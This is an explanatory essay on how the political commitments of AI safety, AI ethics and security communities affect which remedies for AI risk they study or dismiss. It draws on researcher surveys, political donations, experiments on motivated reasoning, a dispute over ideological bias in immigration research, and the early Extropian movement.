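# How a research community's politics shapes which AI safety solutions it considers

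## Whose politics are at issue, and what does it mean to leave a remedy out?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its developers never intended. People who work on the problem have proposed many remedies, a term that here covers any technical, legal or political measure that might reduce the risk. Some have been studied at length, while others have been dismissed in little more than a sentence, and critics on several sides attribute the difference to politics.

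People who share a fear can disagree widely about what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Since 2024 its leaders have called for an international agreement to halt the work everywhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks that superintelligence could arrive within years and that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably. But in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the United States should build it first, through a government-led project with laboratories secured against Chinese spies, because only a country with a comfortable lead has time to pause and get safety right.

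MIRI's leaders and Aschenbrenner disagree partly for a technical reason, since MIRI's leaders think the control problem is much harder than he does. But they also disagree about whether China would keep an agreement and whether the US government could safely own superintelligent AI. Those are political judgements, which people mostly form for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The remedies

Five remedies come up repeatedly. A slowdown is any measure meant to delay or halt the development of dangerous AI, from a funder's decision not to pay for certain work to a ban. An international AI authority would be a body above national governments with the power to inspect or restrict AI development. Its advocates often compare it to the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Compute monitoring means tracking the chips and data centres that developers use to train or run large AI models. It is appealing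 because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that inspectors can count.

Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and change it. Supporters see open release as a safety measure because outsiders can examine the model and no single company controls it, while opponents see it as a hazard because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

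How well one remedy works depends on which others are adopted. An international authority with no way to track chips would have little to inspect, so a person who rules out compute monitoring on principle has nearly ruled out the authority too, perhaps without noticing. Licensing also conflicts with open release, because a licence condition has little effect once anyone can alter the model on their own computer.

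### Three commitments and where they are common

A libertarian commitment is the view that state power is the main danger and that innovation should not require permission. People who hold this view point out that governments have imprisoned and killed far more people than any company has, that emergency powers tend to remain after the emergency ends, and that regulators hear from the large firms they regulate but never from the start-ups their rules kept from forming.

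A progressive commitment is the view that concentrated private power and unequal harm are the main dangers. People who hold it see a few companies owning the models, data and chips. They also see errors by automated systems harming people who had no say in their use, such as a man arrested because face-recognition software picked the wrong photograph.

Someone with a security-state commitment puts rivalry between states first and believes a country must protect its lead. No court enforces promises between great powers, so they think that if a government restrains itself alone, a rival that does not will control the technology and set the terms of its use.

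These are tendencies, and one person can mix them. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, publicly resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, which looks like distrust of the security state. Yet Turner also told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that AI companies should be legally required to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. A libertarian and a progressive may both defend open release, the libertarian out of opposition to regulators and the progressive out of opposition to monopolies.

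Each commitment is nonetheless more common in some research communities than in others. A research community is a group of people who read, fund, review and hire one another while working on the same problem. Three of these communities matter most here. The AI safety community grew largely out of the rationalist movement, which gathers around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, and effective altruism, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Rationalists have long been willing to consider libertarian ideas. AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination, labour and surveillance in systems already in use, more often hold progressive commitments. The security-state commitment is common in national-security think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security.

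Research communities overlap. In 2019, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of effective-altruist work on AI, paid for the founding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Four ways of leaving a remedy out

Suppose two researchers reject licensing. One holds that no government should ever decide who may write software, and considers licensing no further. This is an ideological filter, in which a political commitment rules out a remedy before anyone weighs its benefits and drawbacks. The other researcher asks the same questions about licensing, liability law and outside audits, and concludes that a licensing office could never hire enough people to judge the models. That is a considered rejection, a decision against a remedy after weighing it by the standards applied to its alternatives.

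The two researchers may publish the same conclusion, word for word. The second may also be a libertarian, and her libertarianism may have led her to look for the staffing problem, but whether that problem is real doesn't depend on why she looked. Someone who filters out a remedy also isn't necessarily wrong to do so. For example, a person may be right to refuse to consider mass surveillance under any circumstances.

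A remedy can be left out in four ways. The first is that it never makes the list of options. A minor and innocent example is *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in 2024 by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AE Studio had researchers rate the promise of various research directions, including testing models for dangerous abilities, studying their inner workings, and several theoretical approaches. The reported directions were all technical. Slowing AI down was not among them, though the company asked about it elsewhere in the questionnaire. A reader who took the ranking to cover remedies in general would not notice the omission.

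People may also list a remedy but dismiss it without analysis. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues against slowing AI on the grounds that AI will save lives, so preventing it "is a form of murder". But Andreessen did not estimate how many lives a slowdown might save, or ask whether a short delay differs from a long one.

People may also analyse a remedy and reject it. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had to advise President Biden on whether to restrict the open release of powerful models. Its staff gathered public comments and assessed how much risk open weights added beyond what people could already do with closed models and ordinary tools. They recommended against restrictions for the time being and proposed that the government keep collecting evidence that might change that recommendation. Readers who disagree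 with the result can examine and dispute the reasoning behind it.

Finally, people may favour a remedy in private but not say so in public. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the classic example in 1962. A professor decides, alone in his office, to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting. At the meeting he says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be the only one who objects, so the minutes record no dispute.

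Bachrach and Baratz argued that people exercise power by keeping questions off the agenda as well as by winning decisions, which was how some of their colleagues measured it. People keep questions off the agenda by strengthening values and procedures that make only questions that don't threaten them seem worth raising. Bachrach and Baratz described this as the second face of power and later called it nondecision-making. In a research community, the agenda consists of grant programmes, workshop calls and reading lists for newcomers. A graduate student who sees that no funder pays for work on treaties will pick another subject, without anyone having to forbid the work.

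Critics of the idea reasonably objected that an issue nobody raises leaves no record, so a determined scholar can find suppression wherever she looks. Most conceivable remedies go unlisted because they are bad or because no one has thought of them. Showing that something kept a remedy off the agenda requires evidence beyond its absence, such as a proposal that reviewers turned away or private opinions that differ from public ones.

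### Undone science

Sociologists have a related idea about research itself. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that social movements or civic groups think would broadly benefit the public, but that nobody funds or finishes, or that researchers generally ignore. One of its cases, about chlorine, has the same structure as the quarrel between MIRI and Aschenbrenner.

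Industrial chlorine compounds had polluted the Great Lakes. The chemical industry and the US and Canadian regulators wanted to test substances one at a time and restrict those that proved harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises both countries, wanted to presume the whole class of thousands of chemicals dangerous and phase out most major uses, which they called a chlorine sunset. Jeff Howard, one of Frickel's co-authors, interviewed 27 people connected to the controversy and found that each remedy came with its own research programme and left its own questions unstudied. Testing substances one at a time never became a systematic search for the unsafe ones, and advocates of the sunset said it never could, because there were tens of thousands of compounds and by-products. That approach also left nobody responsible for developing alternatives to chlorine. The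 sunset left a gap too, since someone would still have to work out which chlorine chemicals were safe and essential.

The lack of work on a remedy then counts as evidence against it. After industry had spent a century developing chlorine chemistry, few alternatives existed, so a phase-out looked impractical. One insider at the Commission, who opposed the sunset, granted that a society without chlorine was possible and called people "captives of our past". Similarly, if no one works out how inspectors would verify a halt to AI training, people could reject the halt on the accurate grounds that nobody knows how to verify it.

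However, calling work "undone" assumes that the movement asking for it is right, just as calling a rejection "ideological" assumes that nobody weighed the matter. Frickel and colleagues point out that a research community may see the knowledge a movement values as not worth pursuing. They also describe only a tendency for research to follow the assumptions and interests of whoever sets the funding agenda, with exceptions wherever funders differ. Three of their four cases come from health and environmental science, and they leave open how far the pattern extends to other fields.

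### What surveys found about the safety community

The best-known figures on the politics of safety researchers come from AE Studio, which surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists outside technical alignment in spring 2024. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. YouGov's *Political Viewpoint poll results*, from late 2024, put 26% of US adult citizens left of centre, 24% in the centre and 34% right of centre. The comparison is rough, since the AE Studio respondents were not all American and most of the researchers were under 30.

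| Survey | Who answered | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, 2024 | about 125 alignment researchers | about 55% | 4 people |
| AE Studio, 2024 | about 250 effective altruists | about 80% | 2 people |
| *EA Survey 2022* | 3,567 effective altruists | 76.6% | 2.9% |
| YouGov, 2024 | 3,288 US adult citizens | 26% | 34% |

The much larger *EA Survey 2022* closely matches AE Studio's figure for effective altruists. In the next round, two years later, the left-leaning share fell to about 70%, with 4.5% on the right and 7.3% libertarian.

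AE Studio also measured moral values. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. On liberty, which the questionnaire measures through attitudes to government control and personal wealth, answers covered the whole range, with researchers leaning slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it. The company then trained a statistical model to predict researchers' opinions from their personality and values. For the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", the liberty score was the most useful predictor. This result does not show whether higher liberty scores went with more or less support for the statement, or whether valuing liberty caused the opinion.

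More than 60% of the researchers still agreed with that statement. So a group that leaned mildly towards liberty mostly backed the remedy that libertarians have most reason to dislike, at least when the question left out who would do the slowing. AE Studio wondered how the researchers would react to a government-enforced pause.

Most of the researchers also doubted that current work covers the plausible approaches to alignment well. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) treats this result as a case for neglected approaches. AE Studio pursues such approaches itself, so it has an interest in the finding. The result doesn't show that politics has narrowed the field, because the question was about alignment approaches rather than treaties or licences, and a researcher can think coverage poor for reasons unrelated to politics. The researchers also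 misjudged their colleagues on several questions, which is perhaps more suggestive. For example, they wrongly expected the community to see safety work and capabilities work as incompatible. People who misjudge their colleagues in this way may keep quiet about a view that most of those colleagues share.

AE Studio recruited nearly all of its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so researchers who avoid those forums, possibly because they dislike the politics there, had little chance to answer. It offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible respondent. The alignment donations totaled $3,720, or 93 donations, so about a quarter of the sample of 125 either fell outside the company's definition of a funded researcher or chose no charity. AE Studio reports that stricter exclusions did not change its main results. Even with a random sample of that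 size, the 55% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### What the donations add

Political donations are another kind of evidence, since they cost the giver money and US law makes the larger ones public. *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, published by Transformer in May 2026, reports 302 donations by Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 by OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety. Based on Transformer's average per donor, only about seventy people gave the Anthropic money.

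Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, followed federal filings up to June 2026 and found that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic backed the same side. The employees' favourite candidates for Congress were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats who had written state laws on AI in New York and California. By Mission Local's count, 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and 16 OpenAI employees had given him $86,000. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $50 million to a pro-Trump committee and to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation and spent $6 million against Bores.

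These donors gave money to get more government action, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers as a group rule it out on libertarian grounds. But the donors are a small and unusually rich group, whom the political scientist Zhao Li described to Mission Local as "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions". They also gave in 2026, so their donations are little evidence of what the community would have considered ten years earlier.

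The gifts are weaker evidence of progressive politics in general. Someone who cared only about AI law and wanted to back the people who write it would have given to Bores and Wiener whatever their views on taxes or policing. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a few Anthropic employees gave to Defending Our Values, a committee that supports Republicans. Others gave to Public First, a bipartisan committee for AI safety, but it passed $3.3 million of the $3.4 million it raised in the second quarter to its Democratic affiliate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

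### "Libertarian" or "progressive"?

People describe the safety community as both libertarian and left-wing, usually as an accusation. Critics on the left have long called it Silicon Valley libertarianism applied to a new concern. On the right, the New York Post column *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026) calls the philosophy behind the company's giving "ultra-leftist" and repeats the Bull Moose Project's estimate that 99.8% of political donations from its board, founders and employees went to Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports donations from the company's backers, who are not its researchers and may not share their opinions.

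The same survey answers can be used to call the LessWrong community libertarian or left-wing. *2022 Survey Results* reports that libertarians were the largest group in the LessWrong census, at 33.9%, ahead of liberals at 27.3% and social democrats at 16.4%. But liberals, social democrats, socialists and greens together made up about 52%. Only 165 people answered the question, many of them with no part in AI research, and a year later liberals led libertarians by 32% to 25%.

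"Progressive" is therefore the better single word for how people in the safety community describe themselves, though it fits effective altruists better than alignment researchers. "Libertarian" fits a large minority on LessWrong, and the alignment researchers' values lean mildly that way. A person can be both, since someone who votes for the left may still distrust a government office with power over software.

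The scarcity of conservatives is much clearer and appears in every one of these surveys. AE Studio, which later took the case for AI safety to Republicans, warned that this could cause the problems that a similar imbalance has caused in universities, especially as the community turns to policy. The community has few people to raise objections that would occur first to a conservative. None of these surveys sampled AI ethics researchers or national-security think tanks, so any account of their politics has to rest on what they publish.

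## Does politics change what people believe and what researchers find?

People can lean left or libertarian and still weigh evidence fairly, so knowing how AI safety researchers vote doesn't show whether their politics affects their work. One has to give the same evidence to people with different politics and see whether they draw different conclusions. Social scientists have done this with the general public, often on climate change, and with professional researchers, in one large case on immigration.

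### Solution aversion

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists, or is serious, because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, offered it as a partial explanation of why American Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. They suspected that many Republicans disliked the best-known remedies, carbon taxes and regulation, and doubted the science because accepting it seemed to commit them to those remedies. Another possible explanation is that Republicans find the prospect of warming less frightening.

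In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, and others about a free-market approach built on new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The Democrats' beliefs were the same whichever policy they read about, perhaps because neither policy offends most Democrats.

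The other experiments dealt with air pollution and crime. In the crime experiment, Campbell and Kay told some participants that looser gun laws were the answer to violent break-ins and told others that tighter laws were. When the proposed answer was looser laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. So solution aversion, if it is real, is not limited to conservatives, and a mostly left-leaning research community could show it too.

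The samples were small, with between 120 and 188 participants in each experiment. If about half the people in the climate experiment were Republicans, and half of those read each policy, then each percentage describes 30 to 47 people. With groups of that size, the true gap behind the reported 22% and 55% could be as small as 10 points or larger than 50. A column published the following month, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), gives different figures, 17% and 64%, for what appears to be the same experiment.

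It is also unclear why the Republicans answered as they did. A Republican who reads a forecast and then a call for a carbon tax might infer that an activist wrote the forecast, and discount it. That would be a judgement about the source, possibly a sensible one, and it would produce the same percentages as wishful thinking. Or she might believe the forecast but say she doesn't, to express her opposition to the tax. Experiments that change the name attached to a statement suggest that even experts judge claims partly by who makes them. *Who said or what said* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) reports one such experiment on 2,425 economists.

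### Later tests on climate opinion

Two larger climate studies have appeared since. Both are registered reports, meaning a journal accepted the design before the researchers collected the main data, so it could not later reject the paper for a dull result.

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Campbell and Kay, first tried to replicate the effects of three highly cited messaging strategies. They ran five studies with 3,216 people and found little evidence that the strategies were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

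*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that the messages worked about equally well on both parties, which Voelkel and colleagues call inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages. An online summary of the paper reports 12 significant results out of 90 tests for party differences. Chance alone would produce four or five at the usual threshold, so party probably mattered a little. The message that most changed belief in warming was a plain one about scientific consensus, but *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that even that message moved belief by only a few points.

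This fits poorly with solution aversion, which predicts that a market remedy should make Republicans more willing to accept the science and leave Democrats where they were. Campbell and Kay found a 33-point shift among Republicans alone, while the megastudy found effects of 1 to 4 points that were similar in both parties. But the studies used different measures. Campbell and Kay counted how many people accepted a particular forecast, whereas the megastudy used average movement on attitude scales. Campbell and Kay also compared two opposed remedies with each other, while the megastudy compared each message with a control group. If regulation lowered Republicans' acceptance and the market remedy raised it, the 33-point gap includes both movements. The effect is probably much smaller than 33 points, but these results don't show that there is none.

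Attempts to replicate related findings have had similar results. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* records that Voit and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the finding that environmental appeals phrased in conservative values persuade conservatives. Another entry, *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, records a failed replication from 2024. However, Climate Advocacy Lab, an advocacy group, read two reviews of persuasion research and thought that free-market policies might be among the better ways to reach conservatives. It also warned its members to expect little, because the average message in those reviews persuaded about one person in 43.

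### Do people deny a problem to excuse themselves?

Solution aversion is one kind of motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to believe instead of what the evidence supports. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested for another kind, in which people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour, such as flying or driving a large car.

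They divided 4,000 US adults at random into five groups of about 800. Each person in the first group could take $20 away from a donation to a climate charity and keep it. People in the second group could only decide how to split $20 between two climate charities, so they had nothing to excuse. Everyone in both groups then got a surprise question: out of 100 climate scientists, how many doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming? Accurate guesses could earn up to $4, which made it costly to give an answer for show. (A lottery picked one participant in ten for payment.)

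About 41% of the first group kept the money. If people bend their beliefs to feel better about such a choice, that group should have guessed that more scientists have doubts. Instead, its average guess was 33, compared with 36 in the second group, a difference small enough to be chance. The margin of error still allows for an effect of less than one point in the predicted direction.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann's remaining groups gave similar results. When people could choose between an accurate video and one that played down climate change, about half chose the slanted one, whether or not they had been able to take the money. People who knew in advance that they could watch the slanted video kept the $20 slightly more often (44% against 41%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

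The questions did detect political differences. In the groups that had no chance to take the money, Republicans' estimate of the share of scientists with doubts was 13 percentage points higher than Democrats', and 60% of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats. Beliefs therefore differed by party, but self-interest didn't create such differences. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that motivated reasoning may matter little for climate beliefs, or that people may be protecting their membership of a political group, which is a stronger motive than the one the experiment created. They note that earlier research could not separate motivated reasoning from other explanations because researchers cannot easily vary a person's party.

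This experiment also didn't propose any remedy that participants might dislike. Its result is good evidence against the idea that people deny a problem to excuse their own conduct, but it has little bearing on whether they deny a problem to avoid a carbon tax.

### Researchers with the same data

Members of the public answering a survey have little reason to think hard. Researchers are trained and have colleagues who check their work, so politics might affect them less. But they also make many more decisions before reaching a conclusion, and politics could influence each one.

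The largest test came from a project with another purpose. In 2018 Nate Breznau and two colleagues invited social scientists to use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. The 158 researchers who finished worked in 71 teams. Before seeing the data, each researcher said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Every team first reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect, and then extended the analysis however it thought best.

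The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how much support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were drops in support of 7 points or more, and another tenth were increases of 5 points or more. Breznau and his colleagues concluded at the time that the researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, did not explain these differences.

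Breznau later changed his mind. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After adjusting for the teams' size, skills and academic disciplines, they found that estimates from pro-immigration teams were 8.5 points higher than those from anti-immigration teams. They argued that the original analysis did not find this difference because it compared only teams that had built similar models. If politics affects estimates by leading researchers to build different models, that comparison removes the effect, much as comparing only people with the same diet, housing and doctors would hide the effect of wealth on health.

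Five decisions did most of the work in their account:

- whether to combine the answers about jobs, health care, housing and so on into one score or study each separately;
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble one another;
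- whether to include every country in the survey;
- whether to add the 2016 round of the survey to the earlier ones.

A competent researcher could defend either choice on each of these five decisions. No single decision mattered much alone, but certain combinations reliably gave high or low estimates. Borjas and Breznau found 58 combinations in use and calculated the average estimate for each. They then replaced every model's estimate with the average for its combination, so that the teams differed only in the combinations they had used. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was then 5.8 points, compared with 8.5 originally, so they attributed about two thirds of the gap (68%) to the five decisions. With a different measure of each team's politics, the share was 54%.

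That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the 68% comes from comparing teams with themselves. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of decisions with the lowest average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest, so the averages for those combinations include only those teams' own results. The evidence that the five decisions were responsible for the difference would be stronger if some moderate teams had used the same combinations and got the same results.

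Other participants had also graded the teams' designs without knowing who wrote them or what results they gave. Moderate teams got the best grades on average, followed by anti-immigration teams and then pro-immigration teams. Strong political views may lead to worse research, or reviewers may prefer familiar designs. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design may be closer to the truth.

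The paper doesn't claim that anyone cheated. Its innocent explanation is that a researcher tries a few models, finds a result that makes sense to her, and stops looking. A colleague with other views would have found the same result puzzling and kept going. The project kept no record of the models that teams tried and discarded, so nobody can check whether this happened.

### The reanalysis

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but argued that those numbers depend on a few questionable choices. They object mainly to the adjustment for academic discipline.

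Before any adjustment, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is only 3.3 points. It grows to 8.5 almost entirely because of the discipline adjustment, which compares each team only with teams of the same disciplinary make-up, such as sociologists with sociologists or mixed pairs with mixed pairs. A team alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so it drops out of the calculation. This excluded four teams and their 80 estimates, which according to Auspurg and Brüderl contradicted the idea of ideological bias. When they redrew the categories so that the four teams counted, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they measured the outcome and weighted the teams as Breznau had in the original paper.

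They then ran 84 versions of the analysis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their result that in 81 versions, the effect of ideology could not be distinguished from zero. The other three were the analysis that Borjas and Breznau prefer and two close variants of it. Auspurg and Brüderl also warn that when two variables are barely related until the analyst adds a control, the analyst should justify that control to readers, because this pattern is rare and often means that the model is wrong.

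Borjas and Breznau had argued that a comparison that ignores discipline could mistake the effect of training for the effect of politics, because sociologists and economists learn different methods and also tend to hold different political views. They had also run 883 versions of their analysis, and ideology had a significant effect in 88% of them. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they deny that their paper contains a coding error and stand by its conclusions.

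One side finds the effect in 88% of versions and the other in three out of 84 because they disagree about which versions to include. Borjas and Breznau recombined the choices in their own tables and used a looser significance threshold than usual, one that chance alone would pass one time in ten. Auspurg and Brüderl also changed the discipline categories, the outcome and the weighting, and in some versions they counted each team once, however many models it had submitted. Neither figure is a share of all reasonable analyses, because nobody has a list of those. Ganslmeier and Vlandas made this point in an earlier dispute with Auspurg, writing in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that what counts as a justified model "is itself heavily contested".

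In a version of their reply dated June 2026, Breznau and Borjas take it as a sign of bias that their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reanalysed 110 articles and found that 72% of significant results stayed significant. At that rate, ten failures in a row would be very unlikely if the critics picked papers at random. But people usually write a critical comment because a paper already looks doubtful to them. The critics' record also has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

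It also isn't obvious which answer a pro-immigration researcher would want. Borjas and Breznau assume that she would like to find that immigration strengthens support for social programmes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken that support. *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) reports almost no correlation between researchers' views of immigration policy and their predictions about the result. Borjas and Breznau use this to argue that the effect does not come from honest prior expectations. It also means that these researchers' politics did not come with an agreed answer to defend, though people can hope for a result they don't expect.

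The claim that ideology drove the estimates is unproven, because the effect disappears when four of the 71 teams rejoin the comparison. But the reanalysis doesn't show that politics made no difference. With only nine anti-immigration teams, it could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. It is not disputed that trained people with the same data and the same question produced estimates ranging from a large fall in support to a large rise. Their defensible choices left plenty of room for politics to affect the results.

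### What carries over to AI safety

None of these experiments sampled AI safety researchers. Solution aversion, as Campbell and Kay describe it, leads people to deny a problem, but most safety researchers chose their work because they accept the problem. If the effect exists in AI, it is most likely to appear outside the community, for example in someone who first hears of AI risk from people calling for a world authority and decides that the risk must be invented.

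Inside the community, a dislike of certain remedies could instead affect estimates of how hard the technical problem is. Someone who distrusts governments has reason to hope that engineers can make AI safe without a treaty, while someone who distrusts AI companies has reason to hope that engineers can't. MIRI and Aschenbrenner disagree about this, and each holds the technical view that suits their preferred remedy. They may have formed the technical view first and chosen the remedy because of it, which would be reasonable. The experiments are a reason to ask which came first, but they can't show which did for any particular person.

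These studies also provide little evidence about which remedies get considered. Campbell and Kay chose the two climate policies they showed to participants, and the organisers gave the immigration teams their question and data. Nobody in either study could leave a remedy out, which is the first effect an ideological filter would have.

Experiments on peer review offer more direct evidence, because reviewers help decide what a field publishes and funds. Borjas and Breznau describe two. In 1975 Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether they reported that the activists were better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists were better adjusted. In 2022 Finseraas and colleagues showed Norwegian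 researchers versions of an invented study of relations between the majority and minorities. Researchers who saw the version with a left-liberal conclusion rated the same research design more highly. If reviewers of AI safety work behave this way, a reviewer who dislikes surveillance could give a proposal to study compute monitoring a lower grade for its methods, and the written review would mention only the methods.

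A direct test on AI would be easy to design but hard to run, because there are so few alignment researchers. An experimenter could give safety researchers the same forecast of catastrophe, attach an international ban for half of them and private insurance for the other half, and ask whether they accept the forecast. She could then ask them to name the remedies most worth studying, to test whether the attached policy changes which remedies they consider. AE Studio's survey reached about 125 alignment researchers. With a sample that size split into two groups, she could reliably detect only a shift of about 25 percentage points or more in the share who accept the forecast. Detecting a shift of 4 points, the top of the range in the climate megastudy, would require around 2,500 people in each group, which is probably more than the whole field of alignment research has.

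## Why did AI safety researchers say so little about slowing AI down?

The evidence on whether politics kept AI safety researchers from considering a slowdown is in their own writing on the subject, which goes back more than twenty years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) reported that people around her who feared extinction from AI usually answered the idea with "of course not" and then avoided the subject. Grace founded AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, so she was describing friends and colleagues. One explanation is that part of the field began in a movement that distrusted government, and the field inherited that distrust.

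### The Extropians

In 1988 two graduate students in California, Max More and T.O. Morrow, printed fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. Its readers, the Extropians, wanted to live indefinitely, improve their minds and bodies with machines, and settle space. Most of them saw governments as an obstacle to these goals. One of the movement's five principles in the early 1990s was "spontaneous order", the idea that people coordinate best through voluntary exchange. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (James Hughes, 2002) reports that 56% of respondents to an early 2002 poll of the movement's mailing list called themselves libertarian or anarchist.

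Goertzel described the young Eliezer Yudkowsky as an Extropian and a libertarian. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky's parents had harmed him while trying to help, and Yudkowsky thought governments failed their citizens in the same way. Discussions on Yudkowsky's mailing list led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later renamed itself MIRI.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that asked humanity to give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines, because they were too dangerous. Max More answered within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to forgo technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and weapons, and that governments had already failed to stop the spread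 of nuclear weapons, which are fairly easy to detect. He warned that if only conscientious developers held back, reckless ones would develop the technologies first, so open societies ought to speed up and work on defences. He also objected that ageing and disease kill people every day, and he could not justify delaying the cures.

More distrusted the state, but he did not rest his case on that. He mentioned the objection that giving up these technologies would in practice bring authoritarian control, and left it for another essay. Someone with no libertarian sympathies could have made the arguments he did develop. He also said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. If he meant that, a workable plan for a ban would not have changed his mind. This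 is a kind of ideological filter, though it came more from a commitment to progress than from a commitment to small government.

People who rejected the Extropians' economics shared that commitment. In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, organised the World Transhumanist Association to make room for a wider range of politics. Even so, its founding declaration, which Hughes reproduces, says that people have a better chance of benefiting from new technology by embracing it than by trying to ban it. The declaration describes both extinction through advanced technology and the loss of its benefits to "unnecessary prohibitions" as tragedies.

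### Hughes's charge and Yudkowsky's answer

Hughes, a sociologist on the movement's left, made the political accusation directly. He wrote that Extropians sometimes discussed catastrophes but generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth risking for the reward. He thought the Singularity, the moment when some greater-than-human intelligence appears and transforms the world, appealed to libertarians because it would arrive without any collective action.

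Yudkowsky had seen an earlier version and replied in a January 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*. He said he had probably been the most worried person in a long argument about runaway nanotechnology on the Extropian list. He also implied that the Singularity Institute's work was a form of collective action. He added that few members planned to save only themselves, and that those who said they did were soon marginalized. He also objected that Hughes had explained away a belief without discussing the technical arguments for it.

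Yudkowsky was right about himself, since he took the danger seriously and was working on it. But Hughes's charge and Yudkowsky's answer were both about whether the movement admitted the problem, and a libertarian can fully accept a danger while considering only private remedies. Neither man asked which remedies the Singularity Institute had considered. The one it had chosen needed no government. A small private group would work out how to build a friendly superintelligence and try to build it before somebody else built a hostile one.

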